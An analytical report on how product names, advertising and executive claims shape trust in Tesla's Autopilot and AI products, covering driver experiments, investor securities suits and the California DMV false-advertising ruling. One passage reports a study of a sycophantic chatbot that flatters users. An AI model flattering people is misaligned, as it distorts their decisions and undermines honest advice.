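Experiments can show more clearly than surveys what causes a belief. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020), written for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, describes an experiment with 90 drivers recruited around Washington, DC, who had never used a Level 2 system. All of them learned to use the same Cadillac, with its logos covered. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the system was called "DriveAssist" and emphasized its limits. They told the rest it was called "AutonoDrive" and emphasized what it could do. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver smiled with her hands behind her head, and the narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. Neither version omitted important safety information or included anything false.

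After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers knew that they had to pay attention to the road at all times. But in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking toward the lane, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group that the car would avoid a collision by itself. According to Global Fleet Management, 45% of the AutonoDrive group said the system would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone, compared with 13% of the DriveAssist group.

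McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, likewise knew he was responsible but expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The experiment shows that marketing can make people trust a car too much even when they know they must watch the road, which weakens the argument that a driver who knew his responsibilities could not have been misled. It does not show where McGee got his expectation.

The drivers then used the system on a freeway for about 35 minutes. Afterwards, the groups differed on only three of the eight collision situations, but the gap had narrowed mainly because the DriveAssist group had become more confident. Misunderstandings about what the car could detect persisted. Only 44% of the AutonoDrive group knew that the system did not respond to vehicles beside the car, compared with 84% of the DriveAssist group.

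Singer and Jenness also summarized earlier experiments on whether experience corrects such beliefs. In a 2013 simulator study of adaptive cruise control, people given inaccurate descriptions gradually developed more accurate beliefs as they drove. But in a 2015 study on real roads, drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered. Experience may therefore correct a false belief about something that happens often, such as how the car brakes in traffic, but not one about a rare danger.

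These results mostly concern what people believed or said they would do. A 2018 German simulator study, which Singer and Jenness also describe, measured behavior. The researchers gave some drivers an introduction that encouraged trust in the system and gave others one that discouraged it. Drivers in the high-trust group spent more time looking away from the road, reacted more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. The simulated car was more automated than a Tesla on Autopilot, so the effect on Autopilot drivers could be larger or smaller, but the study is good evidence that a description of a system can change how people drive.

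### Tesla's own surveys

Tesla had also surveyed consumers about what "Autopilot" meant. Judge Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida wrote in a footnote to her summary judgment order in *Benavides* that the surveys indicated that "a significant number of consumers mistakenly believed" the name meant a car could drive itself. She also cited testimony by the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings that the name could make drivers overconfident, and used both to support her conclusion that a jury could find the danger of relying on Autopilot was not obvious.

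The footnote omits how many people were mistaken, whom Tesla surveyed, when, and what it asked. "A significant number" could mean a tenth of those surveyed or more than half. The footnote cites the plaintiffs' statement of facts as its source.

Even so, such surveys are valuable to a plaintiff. Tesla would have trouble dismissing its own research as the work of critics. If it had the results before it sold McGee his car, they would also be evidence that it knew people misunderstood the name. An outside survey is evidence of that only if the company saw it. But if Tesla was right that the only consumer evidence at trial came from McGee, the jury heard little or nothing about the surveys.

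### Trust in chatbots

Research on chatbots has looked more at the products than at what companies claim about them. Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that people often trust chatbots because their design exploits cognitive biases, not because they have proved trustworthy. Habit may also contribute to trust. One participant in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), who used ChatGPT throughout the day, said, "I kind of blindly trust it." But 31 participants volunteered that they distrusted chatbots by default, compared with 19 who said they trusted them, and most did not mention trust.

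The strongest evidence on how the description of an AI system changes people's reliance on it comes from *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment in which people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Explicit warnings slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot. Trust in its performance, for example, fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which was below the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. The warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people.

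If this result holds more widely, a company's disclaimer meant to correct its chief executive's boasts may change what customers say about a chatbot more than how they use it. However, the experiment did not test boasts, and their effects may not simply be the opposite of those of warnings.

### Separating the name, the advertising and the executive

Of these studies, the 2018 IIHS survey comes closest to isolating the effect of a product name, although it could not exclude what people had already heard about Autopilot. The AAA experiment changed the name and the sales pitch together, so it shows their combined effect but not how much each contributed. The German study changed only the introduction, which makes it the best evidence here on advertising, although participants were given an introduction to an experiment rather than a commercial.

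None of the studies isolates the effect of an executive's own words. The closest is one version of the AutonoDrive training, in which a researcher drove the car, dramatically took his hands off the wheel and personally vouched for its reliability. But he was not a famous chief executive, and his endorsement came with the AutonoDrive name and sales pitch.

A better experiment would randomly assign participants to see a claim attributed to Musk, the same claim attributed to Tesla's website, or no claim. Researchers would then compare what people believed and, ideally, how they drove. Attributing the claim to Musk could increase or reduce belief in it, because his fame may make some people believe a claim and others discount it. The experiment would still not measure the cumulative effect of years of his interviews and posts, because most participants would already have encountered them.

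In some cases the plaintiff does not need to separate these influences. When Bloom considered whether the danger was obvious, she looked at the overall impression created by the name "Autopilot", a safety report on Tesla's website, and Musk's claim that universal use of the system would have saved about half a million people. But a survey about the name would help much less in a misrepresentation suit over one of Musk's statements.

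### Surveys as proof of deception

Lawyers who want to prove that a claim misleads people often hire an expert to run a survey with a control group. Some people see the claim, others see similar material without it, and the difference between the two groups' answers is an estimate of how many people the claim misled. In the British figures, the hands-off error was 13 percentage points more common for Autopilot than for Co-pilot, which gives a rough estimate of the effect of choosing the more ambitious name. The estimate is rough because the same people answered questions about both names, and one answer may have influenced the other.

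A company can use the same data in its defense. Tesla could point out that 81% of people in the British survey knew they could not sleep or drink while using Autopilot. This would help against a claim that the name makes people think the car needs no driver, but not much against a claim that the name makes them trust the car to avoid obstacles.

The wording of a question can change the result a lot. Moss and colleagues also asked how much attention a driver must pay with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on, and counted 44% of the answers as wrong. But only 4% of people said no attention was needed. Nearly everyone else who answered wrongly said the driver needed to pay some attention and be ready to take over in some situations, which is a much smaller mistake. A plaintiff's lawyer would quote the 44%, while Tesla's lawyer would quote the 4%. The researchers warned against drawing legal conclusions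 from their findings.

Leading questions can also distort the results. Someone who has never thought about Autopilot may guess when asked whether it is safe to let go of the wheel, and may take the question as a sign that letting go is a real possibility. Phrasing can also change users' answers. Mueller and colleagues found that Autopilot users were especially likely to report some risky activities when asked whether they did them more often with the system on, rather than how often they did them.

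People's survey answers may also differ from their behavior on the road. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), for example, participants imagined riding in cars with AI that the researchers described as either trustworthy or reliable. A defendant can reasonably object that the study did not observe actual driving.

A plaintiff can sometimes avoid these problems by arguing that a term has an established meaning. *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (2025) documents a broad consensus among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that "self-driving" applies only to a system whose user does not need to pay attention. That consensus is good evidence that "Full Self-Driving" is inaccurate, and it does not depend on how a pollster words a question. But experts' usage cannot show how many buyers the name misled, and it is less useful against "Autopilot",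 since an airplane's autopilot also works under a pilot's supervision.

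## Investor lawsuits over claims of autonomy and AI

People who buy a company's shares can also sue over what its chief executive says. They typically argue that a false claim inflated the share price and that they lost money when the truth came out. Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5, a regulation of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule prohibits false statements of material fact, and statements that mislead by omitting something important, in connection with buying or selling securities.

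Investor lawsuits over AI claims have become more common as companies have talked more about AI. According to CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a consulting firm's count of class actions, investors filed 9 AI-related suits in 2023, 23 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Of the 87 filed between 2021 and March 2026, 37 involved AI washing, which means overstating how much a product uses AI or how well its AI works. Claims about demand for AI products or how much business they would bring in were involved in 67 suits. Many suits involved both.

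### What investors must prove

Judge Shalina Kumar of the federal court for the Eastern District of Michigan listed the elements of a Rule 10b-5 claim in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (reproduced on FindLaw), a suit over the company's robotaxis. Investors must show that the defendant made a materially false or misleading statement with scienter, in connection with a purchase or sale of securities. They must also show that they relied on the statement, that they suffered an economic loss, and that the falsehood caused the loss (loss causation). To show causation, they usually point to a day when the truth came out and the share price fell.

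Congress made these suits harder to bring with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. An ordinary complaint only has to be plausible, but under the act investors must identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and allege facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter (intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness). The judge compares that inference with innocent explanations, such as honest optimism, and dismisses the claim unless the inference of scienter is at least as convincing. In most other civil cases, a jury decides what an executive was thinking, often after hearing the executive testify.

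The act also generally stops investors from demanding a company's internal documents until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss. Investors therefore need specific facts about what executives knew before they can get the records most likely to contain those facts. Many rely on former employees, who appear in complaints as anonymous "confidential witnesses".

A provision known as the safe harbor also protects companies' forward-looking statements. A forecast is protected if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, investors must show that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false; recklessness is not enough. The safe harbor does not cover claims about the present. Many remarks are hard to classify because they describe both a project's current state and its future, as when an executive says it is "on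 track."

### Lamontagne v. Tesla

In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, the investors' suit that Hawkins reported on, a California federal judge described many of Musk's claims about self-driving as puffery. The investors challenged statements made between 2019 and 2023 about the safety and capabilities of Tesla's technology and when it would be fully autonomous. They also said Musk had received about $39.4 billion from selling Tesla shares, according to Stempel (2024), in *Judge Dismisses Shareholder Lawsuit Against Tesla, Musk Over Self-Driving Promises*. If so, he had a financial reason to keep the share price high.

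Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the suit on September 30, 2024. The examples below come from Electrek and Goodwin's *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025), a law firm newsletter that also covers the Tesla ruling.

| Why the claim failed | Examples |
|---|---|
| Forecast within the safe harbor | Self-driving appeared "to be on track" and would arrive "aspirationally by the end of the year" |
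| Puffery | The technology was "absurdly safe" and "superhuman" |
| Factual, but not shown to be false | Safety "bears out in the statistics"; "it's really hard to have a serious injury in a Tesla" |

The forecasts quoted here also failed because Martínez-Olguín thought they were too vague for investors to rely on. It is debatable whether "superhuman" is puffery, but Musk did not tie the word to any measure.

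The factual statements came closest to supporting a claim, because Judge Martínez-Olguín accepted that they could be checked. The investors cited crashes and research on the technology's flaws, but this evidence did not date from the time of the statements. It also did not contradict them, because a flawed system can still be safer than ordinary human driving. A former employee said that Tesla's Autopilot department "absolutely" knew Musk was exaggerating, but the judge found this too vague, according to Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025).

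The trial judge left the investors free to amend their complaint, but they also lost on appeal. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel affirmed the dismissal on December 2, 2025, in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). The panel held that Musk had not claimed the technology could drive itself more safely than a human. Because Tesla told people that the technology needed "a fully attentive driver," the judges understood him to mean that a driver using it was safer than a driver without it. That reading would be harder to apply to his remark at the 2016 Code Conference, three years before the period covered by the suit, that the cars could "drive autonomously" more safely than a person.

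The Ninth Circuit also held that "capable of zero intervention drives" did not mean the cars were already fully autonomous, since Musk had said he still had to intervene. At least four of the eight statements about timing were opinions, and the investors had not shown that Musk did not believe them. Tesla had been more cautious in letters to California's motor vehicle regulator, but the letters could not prove that Musk's earlier statements were false.

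To show scienter, the investors cited Musk's claim that he was deeply involved in the engineering. The judges said the investors had not shown that he learned anything specific through this involvement that contradicted his statements. Musk's share sales added little to the investors' case, because he sold after the news that allegedly corrected his claims and may have needed the money to buy Twitter.

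The judges added that Tesla had repeatedly warned investors that the technology was "highly complex" and might take longer than planned, which they thought undermined any inference of fraud. Their reasoning is partly right, because someone who wants to deceive investors about a schedule has little reason to warn them that it may slip. But a general warning about complexity could be accurate even if Musk knew that a particular deadline was impossible.

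The Ninth Circuit panel refused to rehear the case against Tesla, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). Its decision is unpublished, so other courts do not have to follow it, although lawyers can cite it.

### "Funding secured"

An earlier investors' suit against Musk did reach a jury, but it concerned a proposed buyout of Tesla, not self-driving. On August 7, 2018, Musk wrote on Twitter, "Am considering taking Tesla private at $420. Funding secured." He had discussed a buyout with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, but they had not agreed on a price or how much the fund would invest. Tesla's shares rose sharply that day. Musk abandoned the plan later that month.

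The SEC sued Elon Musk for fraud in September 2018, and he and Tesla settled within days without admitting or denying the allegations. Each paid $20 million, and Musk gave up his position as chairman but remained chief executive. Tesla also had to approve his posts in advance if they might contain information important to shareholders. A 2019 revision listed topics that needed approval. Musk later tried to end this requirement, but the courts refused.

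Investors who had traded Tesla's securities that August also sued. In the April 2022 order that Shearman & Sterling described, Judge Edward Chen ruled that the posts were false and that Musk had been reckless about whether they were true. At trial, the investors still had to prove that the falsehood was material and had caused their losses. Musk's lawyer argued that Musk had chosen his words badly but had been serious about the buyout. In February 2023, the jury found for Musk but did not indicate which part of the investors' claim had failed.

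Musk's short "funding secured" post on his personal account exposed both him and Tesla to a fraud case. The post made a specific claim about the present, so it was much harder to defend as a forecast or puffery than most of his statements about self-driving. The SEC, which did not have to prove that anyone had relied on the post or lost money, got a settlement in less than two months, while the investors lost their case after more than four years.

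In *Lamontagne*, the investors argued that the settlement disqualified Tesla from the safe harbor. A company loses that protection for three years if an order bars it from future violations of antifraud rules. According to Goodwin, Martínez-Olguín disagreed because the rule in Tesla's settlement concerned disclosure procedures, not fraud. The appeals judges did not decide the question. Martínez-Olguín also held that the 2018 post was irrelevant to whether Musk had committed fraud in his statements about self-driving.

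### The robotaxi suit

In late June 2025, Tesla held its first public test of robotaxis in Austin, Texas. The cars sped, braked suddenly, drove over a curb, entered the wrong lane and dropped passengers off in the middle of wide roads, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Tesla's share price fell 6.1% over two trading days, erasing about $68 billion in market value. In early August, shareholders sued Tesla and Musk in *Morand v. Tesla*, accusing them of concealing the risk that the vehicles were dangerous.

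Devdiscourse's *Tesla, Elon Musk sued by shareholders over Robotaxi claims* quotes two of the statements shareholders challenged, both from April 22, 2025. Musk said Tesla was "laser-focused on bringing robotaxi to Austin in June," and the company said its approach would allow "scalable and safe deployment" in many places. Musk's statement is a weak basis for a fraud claim because it was about a goal, and Tesla started the test in June. The word "safe" in the company's statement is more useful to the shareholders, but Tesla can argue that the statement was a prediction about how the technology would perform.

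In April 2026, Tesla asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" in *Lamontagne*, according to *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals* (Ruscoe, 2026). That motion is the latest step listed in Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*. The case is before Judge Robert Pitman in Texas, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings are not binding.

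In *Lamontagne*, the appeals judges interpreted Musk's safety claims in light of Tesla's warning that the driver had to pay attention. That interpretation would be less convincing in the robotaxi suit, because Tesla cannot expect a passenger to supervise the car. But the robotaxi shareholders have to show what Musk and Tesla knew in April, and the cars' mistakes in June are only indirect evidence of that. Internal test results from before the launch would help them much more.

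### AI claims at other companies

The suit over General Motors' robotaxis shows what kind of evidence can help a claim survive a motion to dismiss. GM's subsidiary Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued over statements GM and Cruise executives had made about the technology since 2021. Judge Kumar ruled on those statements in March 2025.

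Executives had described Cruise's cars as having "Level 4" autonomy, two levels above Autopilot on the industry's scale. A Level 4 system must do all the driving within the conditions its maker designed it for, and bring the car to a safe stop if it cannot continue. The investors alleged that the cars often got stranded in traffic and that remote operators directed them 2–4% of the time. Kumar held that these facts, if true, contradicted the definition.

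The judge dismissed the claims over "fully driverless" because the companies had consistently explained that the term meant the car had no safety driver, and they had disclosed the remote operators. Cruise's former chief executive, Dan Ammann, had gone further and said the cars could operate "without a human in the loop". A reasonable investor could take this to mean that no human was helping the cars, even remotely. The claim over this remark still failed because the investors had not shown that Ammann knew how often operators intervened.

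The investors had much better evidence against his successor, Kyle Vogt. Vogt had received monthly reports on how often operators intervened, and former employees said someone called him almost every night about cars that had broken down. He had also claimed to know "every inch" of the technology's progress. Kumar contrasted this with *Lamontagne*, in which the investors had not identified any documents showing Musk that his statements were wrong. She let the Level 4 claims continue against Vogt, Cruise and its chief operating officer, but dismissed them against GM's chief executive, Mary Barra. Barra had attended meetings about the technology, but the investors could not show that she had seen the data that contradicted her.

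Executives had also called Cruise's cars "safer than a human driver". The investors' challenge to this statement failed because they gave no figures on how human drivers performed, and evidence that the cars drove erratically did not prove that people drove better.

Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, argue that technical terms are risky for companies because judges find them hard to evaluate and let the claims continue. But Kumar worked through the technical definition and found that the investors had alleged facts that contradicted it. The precise term gave the investors a standard for testing the statement, whereas "fully driverless" meant only what the companies had said it meant. Precision is therefore risky mainly for companies whose products may not meet the standard.

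In February 2026, Kumar released GM and its executives from the investors' remaining claims over misstatements about how ready the robotaxis were for business. The statements had come from Cruise's side, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). Vogt, for example, had said in 2022 that there was "basically zero incremental work to get to revenue." In June, Kim (2026) reported in *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit* that the investors had since asked to represent a class.

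In January 2025, a New York federal judge let a simpler claim proceed against GigaCloud, an e-commerce company that said it used "complex AI software" in its technology. Investors alleged that it relied on manual calculations and a system that took 100 IT employees to maintain. Daily Journal reported that nine former employees who had worked directly on the logistics systems supported the allegation. Whether a company uses AI for a particular task is a question of present fact, and employees who do the work can answer it without knowing how the technology compares with anyone else's.

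Suits with broader claims and less detailed evidence tend to fail. In a suit against the software company GitLab, a judge gave weight to phrases such as "we believe," and noted that former employees had not identified any AI feature that performed worse than promised. Investors in Innodata, a data company, alleged that it had no AI of its own, but their own witnesses acknowledged that it had at least one working AI product, according to Bloomberg Government's *Innodata Defeats Investor Suit Over ‘Rudimentary’ AI Offerings* (2026). The judge dismissed the suit in April 2026 but let the investors try again.

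A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Denies In Part Motion To Dismiss* (2026) describes an investor suit against Five9, a call center software company. The suit survived for reasons unrelated to AI. The judge treated the company's claim of "leadership in AI" as puffery, but he let investors sue over a revenue forecast that executives had repeated in June 2024, because the chief executive had allegedly told employees in May that the business was "struggling."

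Bongiorno, Lewis and colleagues (2026) write in *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules* that AI-washing suits proceed only when investors identify specific, verifiable statements about the present, along with internal facts from the same time that contradict them. Their law firm, WilmerHale, advises companies on disclosure, but the GigaCloud and GM rulings are consistent with their claim. Suits over AI also do not seem unusually likely to succeed. Judges threw out at least part of every case in the nine rulings on motions to dismiss that Law360 reviewed.

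In a pending lawsuit, Apple's investors claim that the company overstated the AI features it was planning for Siri, its voice assistant. Apple responds that there is no proof it knew, when it discussed the features in June 2024, that they would take longer than expected, according to 9to5Mac. Apple moved to dismiss the suit in February 2026, and both sides have finished their written arguments, according to Kessler Topaz, a law firm representing the investors.

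iPhone buyers have done better. In July 2026, a judge approved a $250 million settlement that pays them up to $95 per device, as Miller (2026), in *Apple’s $250 million Siri settlement just got approved, here’s who gets paid*, reported. California's consumer protection laws generally do not require buyers to prove that a company meant to deceive them, which gives a company more reason to settle.

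### Why crash juries hear words that fail in investor suits

The jury in *Benavides* heard Musk's general praise of Autopilot as evidence of what consumers expected. It did not have to decide whether each statement was false or whether Musk believed it, because a sincere mistake can raise consumers' expectations as much as a lie. The investors in *Lamontagne* could not get similar praise before a jury. In an investor suit, the alleged wrong is the statement itself, so whether the executive believed it can decide the case.

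Judges also treat disclaimers differently in investor suits. In *Benavides*, Judge Bloom reasoned that people could watch Tesla's video without reading the blog post that qualified it. Judges in investor suits instead ask how a reasonable investor would understand a statement in light of everything else the company had disclosed. Judge Kumar used an earnings call, a safety report and news articles to interpret "fully driverless," although few taxi passengers would have read them. Investors are in a weak position to object, because they usually argue that the share price reflects all public information, which would include the company's warnings as well as its chief executive's boasts.

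The crash victims also had the advantage of being able to question witnesses and obtain internal documents before the judge assessed their evidence. In *Benavides*, their evidence included Tesla's surveys of what consumers thought "Autopilot" meant. The *Lamontagne* investors lost before they could demand such records.

Tesla's win in *Lamontagne* does little to help it keep the same statements out of a crash trial, because crash victims who were not part of the investors' suit can present their own evidence.

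## Vehicle regulators: the California DMV case and NHTSA

Investors and car buyers have to connect a public claim to their own losses, but a regulator that licenses a company can act on the claim itself. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising and won after a contested hearing. Its case was about product names and website text, not Elon Musk's remarks.

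### The accusation

The Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2019) asked the DMV to investigate Tesla's and Musk's public statements about Autopilot. The DMV confirmed in May 2021 that it was reviewing the company's claims. Fortune (2021) reported that Tesla was then selling a $10,000 "Full Self-Driving" option on its website, where it also told buyers that the cars were not autonomous. Musk was predicting that the cars would drive themselves more safely than humans that year.

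The DMV began formal proceedings in July 2022. The California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) challenged four statements that Tesla had published, mainly on its website, since May 2021:

- the name "Autopilot"
- the name "Full Self-Driving Capability"
- a claim that the system was "designed to be able to conduct short and long-distance trips" with no action by the person in the driver's seat
- a description of a trip in which the owner gets in, and the car works out the destination from his calendar, drives there and parks itself.

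None of these was a remark by Musk. According to WardsAuto, the DMV also gave the judge user complaints and examples from Tesla's emails and social media, so the wider evidence may have included some of his posts. But it is easier to prosecute a company over product names and website text, because customers saw them where they bought the product and Tesla could not dispute that they were genuine. It had questioned whether the recordings in *Huang* were.

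The DMV relied on a state law against untrue or misleading vehicle advertising, a regulation against advertising claims not based on facts, and a general consumer protection law. It acknowledged Tesla's disclaimer that drivers must supervise the car. But it argued that the disclaimer contradicted the original claims, that this contradiction was itself misleading, and that the disclaimer did not cure the violation.

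While the case was pending, California passed a law aimed specifically at carmakers that make driver assistance sound like autonomy. The DMV filed an amended accusation in November 2023. Tesla's response shows that the accusation included a charge under the new law.

### Tesla's defenses

In its formal response, Tesla (2023) argued that the DMV had tolerated the names for years. The department had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. It had investigated Tesla's advertising once in 2014 and twice in 2017 without taking action. It had also drafted a rule in 2016 that would have treated terms such as "self-driving" and "auto-pilot" as claims that a car was autonomous, but removed those terms from the final version.

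This history gives Tesla a reasonable complaint about fairness, because a company needs to know which words its regulator will accept. It is a weaker defense of the words themselves. The DMV could have chosen not to ban a term outright and still objected to how Tesla used it. The DMV's silence also did nothing to inform buyers.

Tesla also argued that the advertising laws violated its right to free speech, both in general and as the DMV was applying them to its "truthful and nonmisleading speech." The second argument fails if the names misled people, because the US Constitution does not protect misleading commercial advertising. The general challenge was one for the courts, because California's constitution bars state agencies from refusing to enforce a statute as unconstitutional unless an appeals court has already struck it down.

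Tesla also objected that it was entitled to a jury. The DMV's case went instead to an administrative law judge, Juliet Cox, who works for a separate state office that hears disputes between agencies and license holders. These judges take evidence from both sides and propose a decision, which the agency can adopt or change. The DMV was therefore both the accuser and the final decision-maker, but it first had to prove its charges to Cox.

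In June 2024, Tesla asked Cox to throw out the case before the hearing. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), Tesla's lawyers argued that the company had repeatedly told drivers to supervise the car, and that "capability" meant only that the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates. Cox refused, agreeing with the DMV that it should have a chance to present its evidence.

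### Judge Cox's reasoning

Cox heard the case in Oakland from July 21 to 25, 2025, and issued her proposed decision on November 20. Tesla had conceded in a disclaimer, which the California DMV quoted in its accusation, that the features did "not make the vehicle autonomous," so the cars' actual abilities were hardly in doubt. The main issue was what Tesla's other words would lead a reasonable person to believe.

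She treated the two names differently. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that she did not find "Autopilot" unambiguously false, since Tesla had long compared the feature to an airplane's autopilot, which still needs a pilot. But she found that a reasonable person could think a car on Autopilot did not need constant attention, and wrote that the name "follows a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers while leaving room for denial. A name that is accurate in one sense can therefore break California's advertising rules if many buyers are likely to understand it in a misleading sense.

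Cox called the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual." Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take it literally. According to the Daily Dot, Cox wrote that the belief the name created was wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter."

Tesla also argued that the sentence about trips with no action by the driver was about the future. Cox rejected this argument because Tesla had written the sentence in the present tense. The fourth statement, about the trip from home, was partly in the future tense ("All you will need to do"), and the DMV did not list it among the advertisements when announcing the decision.

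Tesla argued that its owner's manual and website had made the need for supervision clear, but these disclaimers did not protect it. Liedtke reported in *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license* that the evidence Cox cited included a promotional video of a Tesla apparently driving itself, which stayed on the company's website for nearly four years. Cox's approach to disclaimers was closer to Judge Bloom's in *Benavides* than to that of the judges in the investor suits.

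Cox also considered surveys of people who had seen Tesla's marketing. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* says that a poll by the expert Tesla called found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, and "partly confused" could cover small misunderstandings. Still, a third is high for a poll that Tesla commissioned, and it is close to the share of British respondents who thought Autopilot or Full Self-Driving allowed them to take their hands off the wheel.

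### The penalty and the conflicting deadlines

Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days each. Tesla called this "draconian", but she saw no reason to believe the company would otherwise stop the misrepresentations. She refused to order restitution because the case had not established a measurable financial loss.

The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), published on December 16, sets out the terms of its decision. The DMV adopted Cox's findings about the violations but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing license, so the company's Fremont factory was no longer at risk. It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" and said it would suspend the dealer license for 30 days if the company did not act. News reports differed on these terms. Some described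 a suspension of both licenses that the DMV had put on hold, while others described a threat to sales alone, and they gave the deadline as either 60 or 90 days.

The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, gave the longer deadline when he told reporters that Tesla had 90 days (Mui and Nieves, 2025, *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales*). Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) reported that the 90 days were meant to let Tesla appeal or comply. Gordon may have been adding time for an appeal to the 60 days in the written announcement.

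On February 17, 2026, the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and would avoid suspension. According to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the 2023 accusation.

Tesla also went further than the DMV had asked. In January, it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. It then ended the $8,000 one-time purchase of Full Self-Driving and sold the software only by subscription, for $99 a month. Electrek saw the switch to subscriptions partly as a way for Tesla to escape an old promise that cars sold with the software would eventually drive themselves without supervision. A monthly subscriber has a weaker argument than LoSavio that he paid in advance for a future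 ability.

The order did not obviously restrain Musk. It required Tesla to change its marketing but, unlike the SEC's settlement over "funding secured," did not require anyone to approve his interviews or posts in advance. If he kept making similar claims, the DMV might have to bring a new case and show that his remarks counted as Tesla's advertising.

### Tesla's challenge in court

On February 13, four days before the DMV confirmed that Tesla had complied, the company sued to overturn the decision. Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* that Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order, which it called "deeply flawed." Tesla repeated its argument about the DMV's long silence and said that the department had never proved that consumers were actually confused. The DMV has said it will defend Cox's findings.

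Tesla could consistently comply with the order and challenge it, since refusing to comply would have risked a month without sales in its largest US market. The complaint about proof is harder to assess. The evidence included surveys, but Tesla can argue that they did not show that confused buyers would have driven without paying attention. That gap would be serious in a crash victim's case but matters less in an advertising case, where the question is whether the words were likely to mislead.

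### NHTSA and messages that conflict with the manual

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls, has treated Tesla's public messages as a possible reason for drivers to misuse the cars. It has not accused the company of false advertising.

In May 2024, Gregory Magno, an official in NHTSA's defects office, emailed Tesla about posts the company had shared or endorsed on X, Musk's social network. Some showed or described drivers who were not paying attention. One was about a man who had used Full Self-Driving to get to a hospital during a heart attack. Magno asked Tesla to make its public messages consistent with its instructions to drivers. According to ABC News' *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*, he also pointed to a video of a driver resting his hands on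 his knees while the car travels along local streets. The accompanying text said that the driver was there only "for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself.

The agency released the email that November with a letter about crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog. Magno wrote that drivers may not fully understand the system's capabilities or realize that they must decide where it can operate safely. NHTSA would therefore consider whether the car gave drivers enough information to recognize, in time to act, that the system had reached its limits.

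A safety regulator has reason to compare a company's posts with its manual. The manual and on-screen warnings in a Level 2 car are meant to keep the driver ready to take over when the software fails, and a video of a relaxed driver with his hands on his knees can weaken their effect. The AAA Foundation's experiment with "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist" supports this concern.

The email is much weaker evidence than Cox's decision because it gives one official's view, and nobody tested it at a hearing. An open investigation also doesn't mean that NHTSA has found a defect. In October 2025, the agency opened another investigation, covering 2.88 million Teslas, after linking Full Self-Driving to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Electrek reported that the agency was looking at cars that ran red lights or drove into opposing lanes. The wording of a post can't show how the software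 performs in those situations.

The email is most useful to a plaintiff as proof of notice. After May 2024, Tesla could not plausibly claim that nobody had warned it about the effect of its posts. That notice could support punitive damages for a later crash, but the plaintiff would still have to connect the posts, or Tesla's failure to respond, to the injury. A plaintiff could not use the email to show what Tesla knew before McGee's crash in 2019.

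### Why a regulator does not need a victim

After the DMV's decision, Tesla said on X that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem." The DMV did not need a customer to come forward, but WardsAuto reported that the agency had submitted user complaints. Tesla's statement is therefore doubtful, unless the company meant that no customer had testified.

A court awards damages to compensate for harm, so it has to know who was hurt and whether the defendant's words caused it. The DMV was deciding whether a company should keep a license on the same terms, and it can protect future buyers only if it can act before they rely on a claim. It could therefore judge the claim by what a reasonable consumer would understand, without showing that any particular driver had read the website. By contrast, the Ninth Circuit threw out the buyers' class action because there was no proof that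 all of them had seen the same statement.

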